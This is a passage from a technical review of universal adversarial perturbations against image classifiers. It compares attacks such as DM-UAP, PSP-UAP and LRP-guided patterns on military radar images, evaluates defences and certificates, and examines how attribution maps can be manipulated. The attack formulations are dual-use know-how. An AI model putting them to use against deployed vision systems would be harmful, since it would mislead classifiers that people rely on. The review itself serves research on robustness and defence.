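| ViT-B | DM-UAP | not stated | not reported | 54.6% |
| DeiT3 | PSP-UAP | none | 9.5% | 43.1% |

Real images help most against the source network. Against other networks, PSP-UAP does best in all three comparisons, even though its optimisation uses no photographs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested DM-UAP, and Lee and colleagues tested PSP-UAP, but both groups also tested SGA. SGA's average cross-model rate over the five older source networks was 61.2% in the first group's tests and 63.9% in the second's. DM-UAP beat SGA by about 3 points and PSP-UAP beat it by 6.5, so PSP-UAP's advantage is probably not just a difference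 between laboratories.

The comparison with SGA doesn't show that real images make transfer worse, because Lee and colleagues also rotate, rescale and shuffle their training material, which SGA doesn't do. These transformations make a perturbation less dependent on exact positions. In their ablation on ResNet152, the transformations raise the fooling rate when applied to crops of the perturbation and lower it when applied to plain noise. A fairer test would apply the same transformations to real images.

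Fooling rates also vary widely between target models, which the averages don't show. PSP-UAP's perturbation for VGG16 fooled the similar VGG19 on 92.6% of images but AlexNet on only 50.4%.

### Do they work on vision transformers?

A convolutional network applies small filters across an image, while a vision transformer lets each patch of the image draw information from all the others. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that recent studies have found that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limits when used on transformers.

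In the clearest case, PSP-UAP changed only 9.5% of the labels predicted by DeiT3, a transformer, even with full access to the network. It changed 86.6% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, so the age of the target doesn't explain the failure. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the method being designed for convolutional networks. Transfer to DeiT3 was also weak, with the perturbation computed on ConvNeXt-B changing 13.9% of labels.

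These numbers don't show that transformers are safe. The perturbation computed on DeiT3 barely affected that model but changed 43.1% of labels on the five older convolutional networks, so the optimisation did find a disruptive pattern. The dense singular-vector attack changed 26% of ViT base's labels at the same budget, and the evolutionary attack cut ViT-B/16's accuracy by 22.9 points without using a transformer.

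Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on four transformers but reported only how the perturbations affected convolutional networks. DM-UAP's averages ranged from 39.5% for DeiT-B to 54.6% for ViT-B, compared with 30.1% to 40.5% for plain gradient ascent. White-box results for the four transformers would help settle whether transformers resist universal perturbations in general or only attacks that maximise activations.

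### Training on perturbed images

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the most direct defence, fine-tuning VGG-F on images altered using a set of ten universal perturbations computed for it. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the whole process didn't lower it further.

Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed, replaces the fixed collection with a perturbation that changes along with the network:

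min over θ of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner problem is the attacker's gradient ascent, now with correct labels yᵢ. The outer problem adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss under the worst shared perturbation. In practice, training alternates between a step on δ and a step on θ, and δ carries over from one batch to the next. One backpropagation pass can compute both gradients, so this takes little more computation than ordinary training. Per-image adversarial training takes far more if it runs, say, ten attack steps on every batch before each weight update.

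Alternating steps don't solve the inner problem exactly. The network trains only against the current δ, so it may become vulnerable again to a direction it learned to resist earlier. Testing the defence properly requires freezing the trained network and computing new perturbations from several starting points.

One pattern for all classes can also be a poor training example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a method that builds patterns for individual classes instead, because a pattern meant for every class perturbs each image more than necessary. The method also solves the two halves of the min-max problem in parallel. According to the survey, it defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers better than earlier methods and required less computation for training.

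### Training against dominant features

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the observation that a universal perturbation tends to dominate the image. They pass the activations of a layer through softmax, which gives each neuron a share pₖ, and compute the entropy

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is 1.39 if four neurons have equal shares, but 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. In deep layers, images with a universal perturbation had much lower entropy than clean ones, close to that of the perturbation alone. In shallow layers, perturbed and clean images were hard to tell apart.

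The defence fine-tunes an existing network on at most 5% of its training set. For each clean image, it takes gradient steps within a small budget to create a version with low entropy in a late layer. It then trains the network to classify both versions correctly, minimising

α L(low-entropy image) + (1 − α) L(clean image)

The defender doesn't need to compute any universal perturbations or know which class an attacker will target. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the procedure took 8 minutes on one graphics card. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 71.4% to 0.2%, and accuracy on perturbed images rose from 13.4% to 61.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 percentage points. VGG19 was harder to repair. After 36 minutes, targeted attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time, and accuracy on perturbed images was 43.1%.

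Sun and colleagues compare their method with several alternatives. The first row gives averages over seven networks trained on five datasets. Without the CIFAR-10 network, the average accuracy under attack would fall to 67%.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Targeted success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 69% | 3% | −2 points |
| Extra layers that repair vulnerable features | 47% | 1% | −2 points |
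| Fine-tuning on ten known universal perturbations | 48% | 22% | 0 points |
| Per-image adversarial training, target known | 46% | 17% | −10 points |
| Per-image adversarial training, untargeted | 30% | 46% | −17 points |
| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 82% | 2% | −11 points |
| DensePure, repeated denoising and a majority vote | 80% | 1% | −12 points |

The paper presents most of these alternatives as averages over six networks, but the last two rows can't be comparable averages. The networks' clean accuracy averaged about 81% before any defence, or 83% with the CIFAR-10 network included. Losing 11 or 12 points would leave it near 70%, well below the 80% or more reported on perturbed images. These two rows probably come from a subset of easier datasets, so it's hard to say whether Democratic Training is weaker or stronger than TRADES.

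The test is also easier to pass than the one from 2017. The main experiments appear to reuse perturbations computed before the repair, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed new ones for the repaired network. A low success rate for targeted attacks also doesn't guarantee that the network resists untargeted perturbations. The accuracy column counts all errors, but it was measured only under targeted attacks.

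### Cleaning the image before classification

A defender can process each image before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three such defences against DM-UAP. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, left an average fooling rate of 80.1%. NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations, left 50.9%. DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, left 39.7%.

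JPEG compression worked better against PSP-UAP, though the two papers may have used different compression settings. Lee and colleagues found that compression cut PSP-UAP's white-box fooling rate on ResNet152 from 85.7% to 58.6%.

The DiffPure result may make the defence look worse than it is. Plain gradient ascent and SGA both scored 37.8%, almost the same as DM-UAP, and the rates varied little between networks. This may be because DiffPure changes many labels even without a perturbation, and the fooling rate counts those changes too. Measuring the fooling rate on purified clean images would show how much of the 39.7% comes from the attack. Accuracy would be a more useful measure.

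These defences also assume that the attacker ignores the cleaning step. An attacker who knows about it can try to include it when computing the perturbation.

### Penalising the Jacobian

If the network's scores change little when the pixels change, no small perturbation can do much. To encourage this, a defender can add a penalty to the training loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²_F ]

J(xᵢ) is the Jacobian of the scores, and ‖J‖²_F is the sum of its squared entries. Stacking the Jacobians for all the images, as in the singular-vector attack, gives a matrix whose largest singular value is σ₁. For a small perturbation δ, the total squared change in the scores is at most about σ₁²‖δ‖². The squared singular values add up to Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²_F, so σ₁ must be small whenever the penalty term is.

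The penalty helps only if the classification loss keeps the scores well separated while their sensitivity falls. Halving every weight in the toy cat-and-dog classifier, for example, would halve both the Jacobian and the gap between the scores, so the distance to the boundary would stay at 15.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. A faster method estimates the penalty from the gradient of a random combination of the scores. After rescaling, the squared length of that gradient equals the penalty on average. The larger weakness is that the penalty controls the network's sensitivity only very close to each training image, while universal perturbations move images much further.

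### Does per-image robustness protect against universal perturbations?

It does, provided the norm, budget and images are the same. Let ℓᵢ(δ) be 1 if δ changes the label of image i and 0 if it doesn't. Then

max over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(δ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓᵢ(δᵢ)

The left side is the highest fooling rate that any universal perturbation can reach. The right side is the share of images that can be fooled when the attacker may choose a different perturbation within the budget for each image. A universal attacker has to use the same perturbation on every image, so the left side can't be larger. For example, if at most 20% of images can be fooled individually, no universal perturbation can have a fooling rate above 20%.

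The bound requires the true worst case for each image. A per-image attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists, so good results against one attack are evidence of robustness but don't guarantee it.

The toy cat-and-dog classifier shows why the reverse fails. It labels the earlier image "cat" by a margin of 45 and a second image, (100, 140, 150), "dog" by the same margin (140 to 95). With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the perturbation (−10, +10, −10) changes the first label and its opposite changes the second, so a per-image attacker can fool the classifier on both. A shared perturbation can fool it on only one, because no single vector fools a two-class linear classifier on images from both classes.

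### Certificates for a shared perturbation

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can lower accuracy below a stated level, so it gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. Attacks give only an upper limit, because a better attack might do more damage.

In the toy example, a perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) changes the cat score's lead over the dog score by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃. With a budget of 10, this sum is always between −50 and +50. Since 50 is more than 45, a per-image certificate fails for both images and guarantees 0% accuracy. A certificate for universal perturbations can guarantee more because δ is the same for both images. The first image changes label only if the sum is below −45 and the second only if it is above +45, so no single δ can change both labels. If both original labels are correct, this proves an accuracy of at least 50%.

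For a deep network, a certifier can bound each neuron's value layer by layer. The resulting guarantee is valid even if the certifier treats each image separately, but it is stronger if the certifier also tracks how the bounds for different images depend on the shared perturbation δ. Either way, the proof covers only the images used to compute it, and extending it to new images requires a statistical argument.

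Training a network to pass per-image certificates tends to reduce its ordinary accuracy, and some of that loss is unnecessary if the only threat is a shared perturbation. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduces CITRUS, a method that trains for the weaker requirement of resisting shared perturbations. CITRUS achieved up to 10.3% higher accuracy on clean images than traditional certified training, and the best certified accuracy against universal perturbations at the time. It doesn't aim to protect against an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image.

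## How can attribution maps guide a universal perturbation?

The attacks described so far choose a perturbation from the network's class scores or hidden activations. Some researchers use an attribution map instead and call the result an explainable attack. The word "explainable" covers at least three different aims:

- The attacker wants to change the label and uses a map to decide how or where to alter the pixels.
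- The attacker wants to control the map itself. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, look for one perturbation that changes the labels of most images but leaves their maps as they were.
- The researcher treats the finished perturbation as the explanation, and studies it for patterns that the network responds to.

Heidarizadeh and colleagues cite three earlier papers on explainable attacks as "single-stage universal attacks", but only one, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, appears to compute a universal perturbation. The other two, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, manipulate attribution maps with a separate perturbation for each image. So the literature on explainable universal attacks is smaller than the citation suggests.

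### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The map in Wang and colleagues' attack comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works back from the output to the pixels. In the version that Heidarizadeh and colleagues use, the chosen class starts with a relevance of 1 and every other class with 0. LRP then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each of them raised its value. This is the z+ rule:

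Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ wᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖ wₖⱼ⁺ ] Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero.

One layer is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, with activations 1 and 2, and the network has two classes.

| Class | Weights | Contributions | Score | Relevance |
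|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 and 2 | 5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 and 4 | 5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

For class A, the first neuron contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and the second 1 × 2 = 2, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4. The rule only divides the relevance that the layer above passes down, so each class's total stays at 1 all the way to the pixels, a property called conservation. The first layer needs a slightly different rule because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, but that rule also conserves relevance.

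Both classes score 5, yet their maps differ. An LRP map that starts from 1 shows how a score is divided among the inputs, but not how high the score is or which class scores highest.

There are several LRP rules, and they behave differently. Another common one, the ε-rule, keeps the negative weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ)) ] Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the total input to neuron j, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance is only approximately conserved, because zⱼ includes the neuron's bias, which absorbs some of it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that without ε, this rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input in a network built only from weighted sums, ReLU and max-pooling.

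### What can a loss on the map measure?

An attacker can target the map by running ordinary gradient ascent or descent on a number computed from it. Conservation limits which numbers are useful. Suppose a perturbation changes the two hidden activations from (1, 2) to (2, 1). Class A's contributions become 6 and 1, so its score is 7 and its relevance values are 0.86 and 0.14. Class B's contributions become 2 and 2, so its score is 4 and its relevance values are 0.5 and 0.5. The perturbation breaks the tie and changes both maps, but each map still adds up to 1, so a loss that only adds up relevance would not change.

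Some versions of LRP start from the class score instead of 1. Under the z+ rule, the total relevance for each class would then equal its score, 7 or 4. Lowering a class's total relevance would be the same as lowering its score, which ordinary attacks already do. A loss based on z+ maps does something new only if it depends on where the relevance falls.

The loss in Heidarizadeh and colleagues' paper combines the total positive and negative relevance of two classes, so it would always be zero if relevance were conserved exactly. Their attack does change labels, so their code presumably differs from the rules in the paper.

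### The universal attack on LRP maps

In the conference paper *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generated by Attacking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2020), Wang, Huang and colleagues generate universal perturbations by attacking heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. They describe their method as the first to do this, and claim that it improves both the fooling rate and cross-model transfer on ImageNet compared with "traditional" algorithms. The same four researchers followed the paper with a book chapter, *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generated by Using Attention Information* (2022).

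The chapter's abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the algorithms compared, so the size of the improvement is unclear. "Traditional" could mean the original algorithm, whose fooling rates on other networks averaged about 52% and left plenty of room for improvement. The comparison also can't include DM-UAP or PSP-UAP, which appeared in 2025. The claim is therefore weak evidence that LRP maps help an attacker today.

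### "Universal" across networks

Two of the four researchers, Huang and Yang, also co-wrote *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020), which presents a better documented attack. This attack uses LRP-type maps too, but it computes a separate perturbation for each image, and "universal" in the title means that it works across networks. Running it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with VGG19 as the source network, produced a dataset on which 13 ordinarily trained networks had error rates above 85%. The perturbations may change a single colour value by up to 25.5, whereas universal perturbations are usually limited to 10.

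The paper is still useful because it compares several losses on the same kind of map. The maps come from SGLRP, a variant that starts from the gradient of the softmax probability. This gives some classes negative starting values, so the total size of the map can vary. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet50 with each loss and measured the errors of seven other networks. The table shows the average of those errors for each loss.

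| What the attack changes | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only (projected gradient descent) | 44.1% |
| Shrinks the correct class's map | 48.3% |
| Moves the correct class's map away from its original pattern | 48.2% |
| Lowers the correct class's total minus the runner-up's | 37.8% |
| Lowers the ratio of the correct class's total to the runner-up's | 54.1% |
| Lowers the same ratio and raises the classification loss | 57.4% |

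Attacking the map can improve transfer by about 13 percentage points, but the result depends heavily on the loss. Using the difference between the two totals as the loss worked worse than the ordinary classification loss, while using their ratio worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that a ratio helps because the values in these maps vary a lot between models. The best attack also keeps the ordinary classification loss, so only part of its strength comes from the map.

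A universal version would average such a loss over many images while keeping a single perturbation. It is unclear whether this would preserve the 13-point gain. A per-image perturbation can follow that image's map, but a shared one has to disturb maps centred on different objects in different places.

Chen and colleagues argue that the perturbation transfers well because VGG19, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 produce similar heat maps for the same photograph. Disrupting one network's map therefore probably disrupts the others' as well. That is plausible, but the maps could also be similar because they mostly trace the contours of the photograph, which is the same for every network.

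### Placing a pattern on radar targets

A map can also decide where a universal pattern goes. Du, Bi and colleagues, in *ULAN*, a preprint posted in 2022, attack classifiers that recognise military vehicles in radar images. A vehicle fills only a small part of such an image, and the rest is background clutter that has little influence on the label. The researchers therefore train a generator to produce a pattern of 44 by 44 pixels, a quarter of the area of the 88 by 88 image. Training works as follows:

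1. The generator turns random noise into a pattern.
2. LRP, with the ε-rule, computes a map for each image on a substitute network, VGG16-BN. The researchers blur the map and reduce it to black and white.
3. They find the centroid of the white area, which is the average position of its pixels.
4. They centre the pattern on that point, shift it at random by up to five pixels in each direction, and add it to the image.
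5. The network under attack classifies the result, and the generator's weights move in the direction that lowers the loss.

For an untargeted attack, the loss is

−log(1 − p) + ω‖x* − x‖₂

where p is the probability that the network gives the true class, x is the original image and x* is the altered one. The weight ω is 0.5 by default. No part of this loss depends on the map. LRP chooses the location, and an ordinary attack on the class probabilities determines the pattern.

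This perturbation is universal in a weaker sense than usual. Its pattern is fixed, but its position changes with the image, so the attacker has to run the substitute network and LRP on every new image. With a full-image perturbation, the attacker only has to add it to each image.

The local pattern has the advantage of staying on the target. A full-image perturbation can fail if the classifier crops the picture differently than the attacker expected, because part of the pattern is then missing. Du and colleagues call this perturbation offset.

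Their tests use the MSTAR collection, which has ten vehicle classes, 2,747 training images and 2,426 test images. The table gives test accuracy when the crop is the one the attacker expected. The attacks in the third and fourth columns use the same kind of generator, a U-Net, with and without placement by LRP. UAN is an older generator method.

| Network | Before | Local pattern placed by LRP | Full image, U-Net | Full image, UAN |
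|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNets-BN | 98.2% | 31.5% | 28.1% | 29.1% |
| VGG16-BN | 96.2% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 10.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.3% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 11.9% |
| InceptionV3 | 92.9% | 23.0% | 22.6% | 14.6% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 16.1% | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| ResNeXt50 | 96.4% | 17.4% | 13.3% | 11.0% |

The local pattern does almost as much damage as the full-image U-Net pattern, and slightly more on ResNet50. It covers a smaller area, but the two patterns have almost the same ℓ2 norm, about 2.9 on average, so the local one changes each pixel it covers by roughly twice as much. UAN does the most damage on every network except A-ConvNets-BN, but its perturbations are larger, with an average norm of 3.8.

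The gap is similar for targeted attacks. With the local pattern, the networks classified 80% to 90% of images as the chosen class, depending on the network, compared with 88% to 94% for the full-image U-Net. Du and colleagues also report that five training images per class were enough to cause a misclassification rate above 70%.

These comparisons show that a pattern on the vehicle is efficient, but not that LRP is needed to find the vehicle. The random cropping moves a centred target by up to 20 pixels in each direction, so the attacker needs to locate it, but using the brightest region of the radar image might work just as well as LRP. Comparing LRP placement with placing the same pattern by brightness and at random would show how much the map contributes.

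Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, apply a similar idea to aerial and satellite images. They combine a generator with an attention mechanism that selects regions, then fine-tune the perturbation on those regions so that it misleads the classifier with fewer changes.

### Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

These attacks can explain a network's decisions only if the attribution maps do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two tests of the maps. In the first, they replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network's decision should change. In the second, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and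 compare its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer's weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network.

The gradient multiplied by the input gave a mixed result. After the top layers were randomized, the bird was still visible in the map, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original. Someone who looks only at absolute values could therefore mistake such a map for a valid explanation. Adebayo and colleagues found the problem especially noticeable in images with an empty background, where the shape of the input dominates the product. The LRP rule in ULAN is closely related to this product, and radar images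 have a compact target on a weak background. Similar maps from six radar classifiers may therefore reflect the shape of the vehicle more than anything the classifiers have in common. This matters less for ULAN than for explaining a classifier, because ULAN only needs the vehicle's position.

Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to LRP with the z+ rule and found that it fails too. They explain that the rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which sends every input vector in the same direction. Once that happens, the starting class can change only the overall scale of the map.

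The earlier two-neuron example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose we add more layers below it, each with two neurons. In every layer, the rule sends 60% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and it splits the second neuron's relevance 40% to the first and 60% to the second.

| Position | Map for class A | Map for class B | Difference in the first value |
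|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| One layer down | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.08 |
| Two layers down | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.488, 0.512) | 0.016 |

Every layer shrinks the difference to a fifth of its previous size, because the shares depend on the image and the weights but not on the class. Conservation doesn't prevent this, since all the maps still add up to 1.

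Negative relevance can stop the collapse. If the shares were (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2), each pair would still add up to 1, but each layer would multiply the difference by 1.4. In real networks, Sixt and colleagues found that LRP rules that give enough weight to negative contributions don't converge, but their maps are noisy.

The theorem applies to an infinite product of matrices and excludes some cases, such as matrices whose limit has columns at right angles. Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones because small filters mix only neighbouring positions. To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random vectors, propagated them back and compared the results using cosine similarity. They used 200 validation images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50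 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all the methods they classed as modified backpropagation converged except DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative relevance can affect each other.

One illustration shows two z+ maps computed on VGG-16 for the same photograph, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". The maps look almost identical. After scaling both to between 0 and 1, the reported ℓ1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

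The result suggests that if z+ maps hardly depend on the class, an attack on them mostly changes the activations in the early layers. The singular-vector method and TRM-UAP already attack early layers effectively without using attribution maps. An attack on LRP could therefore have a high fooling rate and transfer well even if the LRP maps explained little about the classifier's decision.

### The reply from LRP's authors

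Several of LRP's developers dispute the value of the randomisation test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a good map should be sensitive to the network's weights, but argue that a map can fail the test for other reasons.

Their first objection concerns the measure of similarity. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after randomisation using the structural similarity index, SSIM, and a low value counts as a pass. For two patches of the maps, A and B, one factor in SSIM is

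(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches give 1, while unrelated noise gives 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that produced pure noise would pass easily, although its maps would say nothing about the network. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success in the test may come from the noise.

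The second objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of the computation intact. In a network g(φ(x)), φ stands for the lower layers, which stay trained, and g for the upper layers, which are randomised. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. An accurate map should give that pixel a relevance of about zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should partly agree. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16, features such as the surface of a lake remained irrelevant, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant.

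Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, change even less. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated, so the explanations should also be similar.

The third argument comes from a test in which Binder and colleagues blurred the image regions with the highest scores in a map and measured how the prediction changed. Several variants of LRP and guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. This ranking is close to the reverse of the one from the randomisation tests.

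These objections are strong against using randomisation scores to rank methods, but weaker against Sixt and colleagues' central finding. The cat and dog maps come from the same trained network, so neither noise in the comparison nor leftover structure after randomisation can explain why they are nearly identical. The theorem doesn't rely on randomised weights either.

The two sides also aren't always discussing the same rule. In their VGG-16 example, Binder and colleagues used a mixture of rules, including one that keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers. Heidarizadeh and colleagues used the z+ rule in every layer except the first, the case the theorem covers most directly.

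The occlusion result and the cat-and-dog result can both be correct. In a photograph of a single animal, blurring the animal lowers the score of the right class, so a map that marks the animal does well on the occlusion test. The same map can be nearly useless for explaining why the network chose one breed over another. LRP with the z+ rule is therefore good enough for placing a pattern on an object, but its maps are poor evidence about a particular class.

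More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that papers leave unstated, including modified backpropagation rules. A paper that uses LRP should at least state the rule for each layer, the starting value, and whether the analysis uses the signs.

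### Can a map explain an attack that optimised it?

Even a reliable attribution map is much weaker evidence once an attacker has optimised it. Suppose the loss falls when a perturbation reduces the relevance of a car's pixels. If the LRP map then shows less relevance on the car, the optimisation worked, but this doesn't establish that the network relied on those pixels before the attack or that the change in relevance caused the new label.

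The two-neuron example shows that a class's attribution map can change a lot without any change in its score. If the activations change from (1, 2) to (1.5, 0.5), class A's contributions become 4.5 and 0.5. Its relevance shifts from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), but its score is still 5.

Ordinary universal perturbations also change attribution maps, even though they aren't optimized to do so. Ning and colleagues compared maps of clean and perturbed images using three methods, including Grad-CAM, and found large differences. A changed map is therefore not unique to attacks on LRP. The natural control is an ordinary universal perturbation with the same budget and fooling rate. If its maps change in the same way, the map-based loss has had no additional effect on the explanation.

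Researchers could also check the perturbed images with an attribution method that the attack didn't optimise, preferably one that treats the network as a black box. Removing the perturbation from part of the image would be an even more convincing test. If relevance has moved from the car to the road, removing the perturbation from the road alone should restore the label "car" more often than removing it from an equally large area elsewhere.

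Unlike a per-image attack, a universal perturbation is the same for every image, so a researcher can compute an attribution map for the perturbation alone and compare it with the maps of many perturbed images. Where the perturbation dominates the class scores, as it did in VGG16 and VGG19, the maps may all show relevance in the same places, whatever the images contain. The researcher could then learn about the perturbation from these maps, but little about which parts of the original images the network uses.

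## Can one perturbation change the explanation?

A single universal perturbation can change the attribution maps of many images while leaving most labels unchanged. It changes the maps less than a perturbation computed for each image separately. An ordinary universal perturbation, computed only to change labels, often changes the maps nearly as much as one designed to alter them. An attacker may also want to change the labels without changing the maps, but universal attacks have so far only partly achieved this.

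### Changing one image's map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, attack the map of each image separately. They look for the δ that solves

max over δ of D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label for x and x + δ

Here I is the attribution map and D measures how much two maps differ. The researchers scale every map so that its absolute values add up to 1, which means an attack has to move importance from some pixels to others. They try three goals:

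- The top-k attack lowers the share of importance on the k pixels that originally scored highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack concentrates importance in a region chosen beforehand.

Each attack takes 300 small steps and returns the most successful image that still has the original label. Each step uses the gradient of the map, which is itself a gradient. In a ReLU network that second gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the researchers replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, to compute the steps. They then test the resulting image on the original network.

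The main test used SqueezeNet, 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and three kinds of map: the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one; and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences in activation from a reference. Both the top-k and the mass-centre attack changed the maps far more than random noise did. In an example of the targeted attack, the highlighted area moved from a truck to the cloud above it, while the label stayed "trailer truck".

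Random noise alone was enough to change which pixels scored highest, though. When every pixel value moved up or down at random by 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three kinds of map, but the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. The exact ranking of pixels in a speckled map is easy to disturb, so a low overlap doesn't mean that a person would notice a difference. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the movement of the map's centre of mass matched visible changes best.

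### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, go further and choose the whole map in advance. They minimise

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image, h(x′) is its map, hᵗ is the target map and g gives the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the outputs in place. The weight γ sets the balance between them.

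For each of six attribution methods, the researchers took 100 ImageNet images and gave each one the map of another random image as its target, such as a cat's map for a photograph of a dog. VGG-16's predicted label stayed the same for every image, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results.

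One of the six methods was LRP with the z+ rule, whose maps barely depend on the class. Such maps can evidently still be unstable when the image changes.

### Why can a tiny change move a map?

If a class score equals the larger of two pixel values, the image (100, 99) scores 100. Slightly changing the first pixel changes the score, but slightly changing the second does not, so the gradient map is (1, 0). The perturbation (−1, +1) turns the image into (99, 100), which still scores 100 but has the gradient map (0, 1). The label also stays the same if no other class scores above 100.

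Images with equal scores form a surface, which in this example is two straight lines that meet at a corner. The gradient is always at right angles to the surface, so it jumps when the image moves round the corner. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general bound for networks that use softplus. If n(x) is the gradient divided by its length, and images p and q have the same score, then under mild conditions

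‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

Here d is the shortest distance between p and q along the surface, λ is the strongest curvature nearby, C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply softplus bends. A very large β makes softplus almost identical to ReLU. λ describes the surface where one class's score is constant, whereas the geometric account of universal perturbations concerns the boundary between two classes.

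The bound suggests remedying this by computing the map with a smaller β, without changing the classifier. In the two-pixel example, softplus replaces the ReLU implicit in "the larger of the two".

| Activation used for the map | Map at (100, 99) | Map at (99, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 0.1 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

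On real manipulated images, lowering β brought back the original maps. Attacks that targeted the smoothed maps directly were also much less effective. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, compared with one for softplus.

Smoothing makes the map less accurate for the network in use. In the last row of the table, the map gives both pixels nearly equal importance, although only one of them affects the real score at that point. A smoothed map is accurate for the smoothed network, but that network differs more from the one in use as β falls.

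The bound is also only an upper limit, so strong curvature permits a large change in the map but does not guarantee one. The theorem covers only gradient maps. The better evidence for the curvature account comes from experiments, in which smoothing also made LRP maps harder to manipulate.
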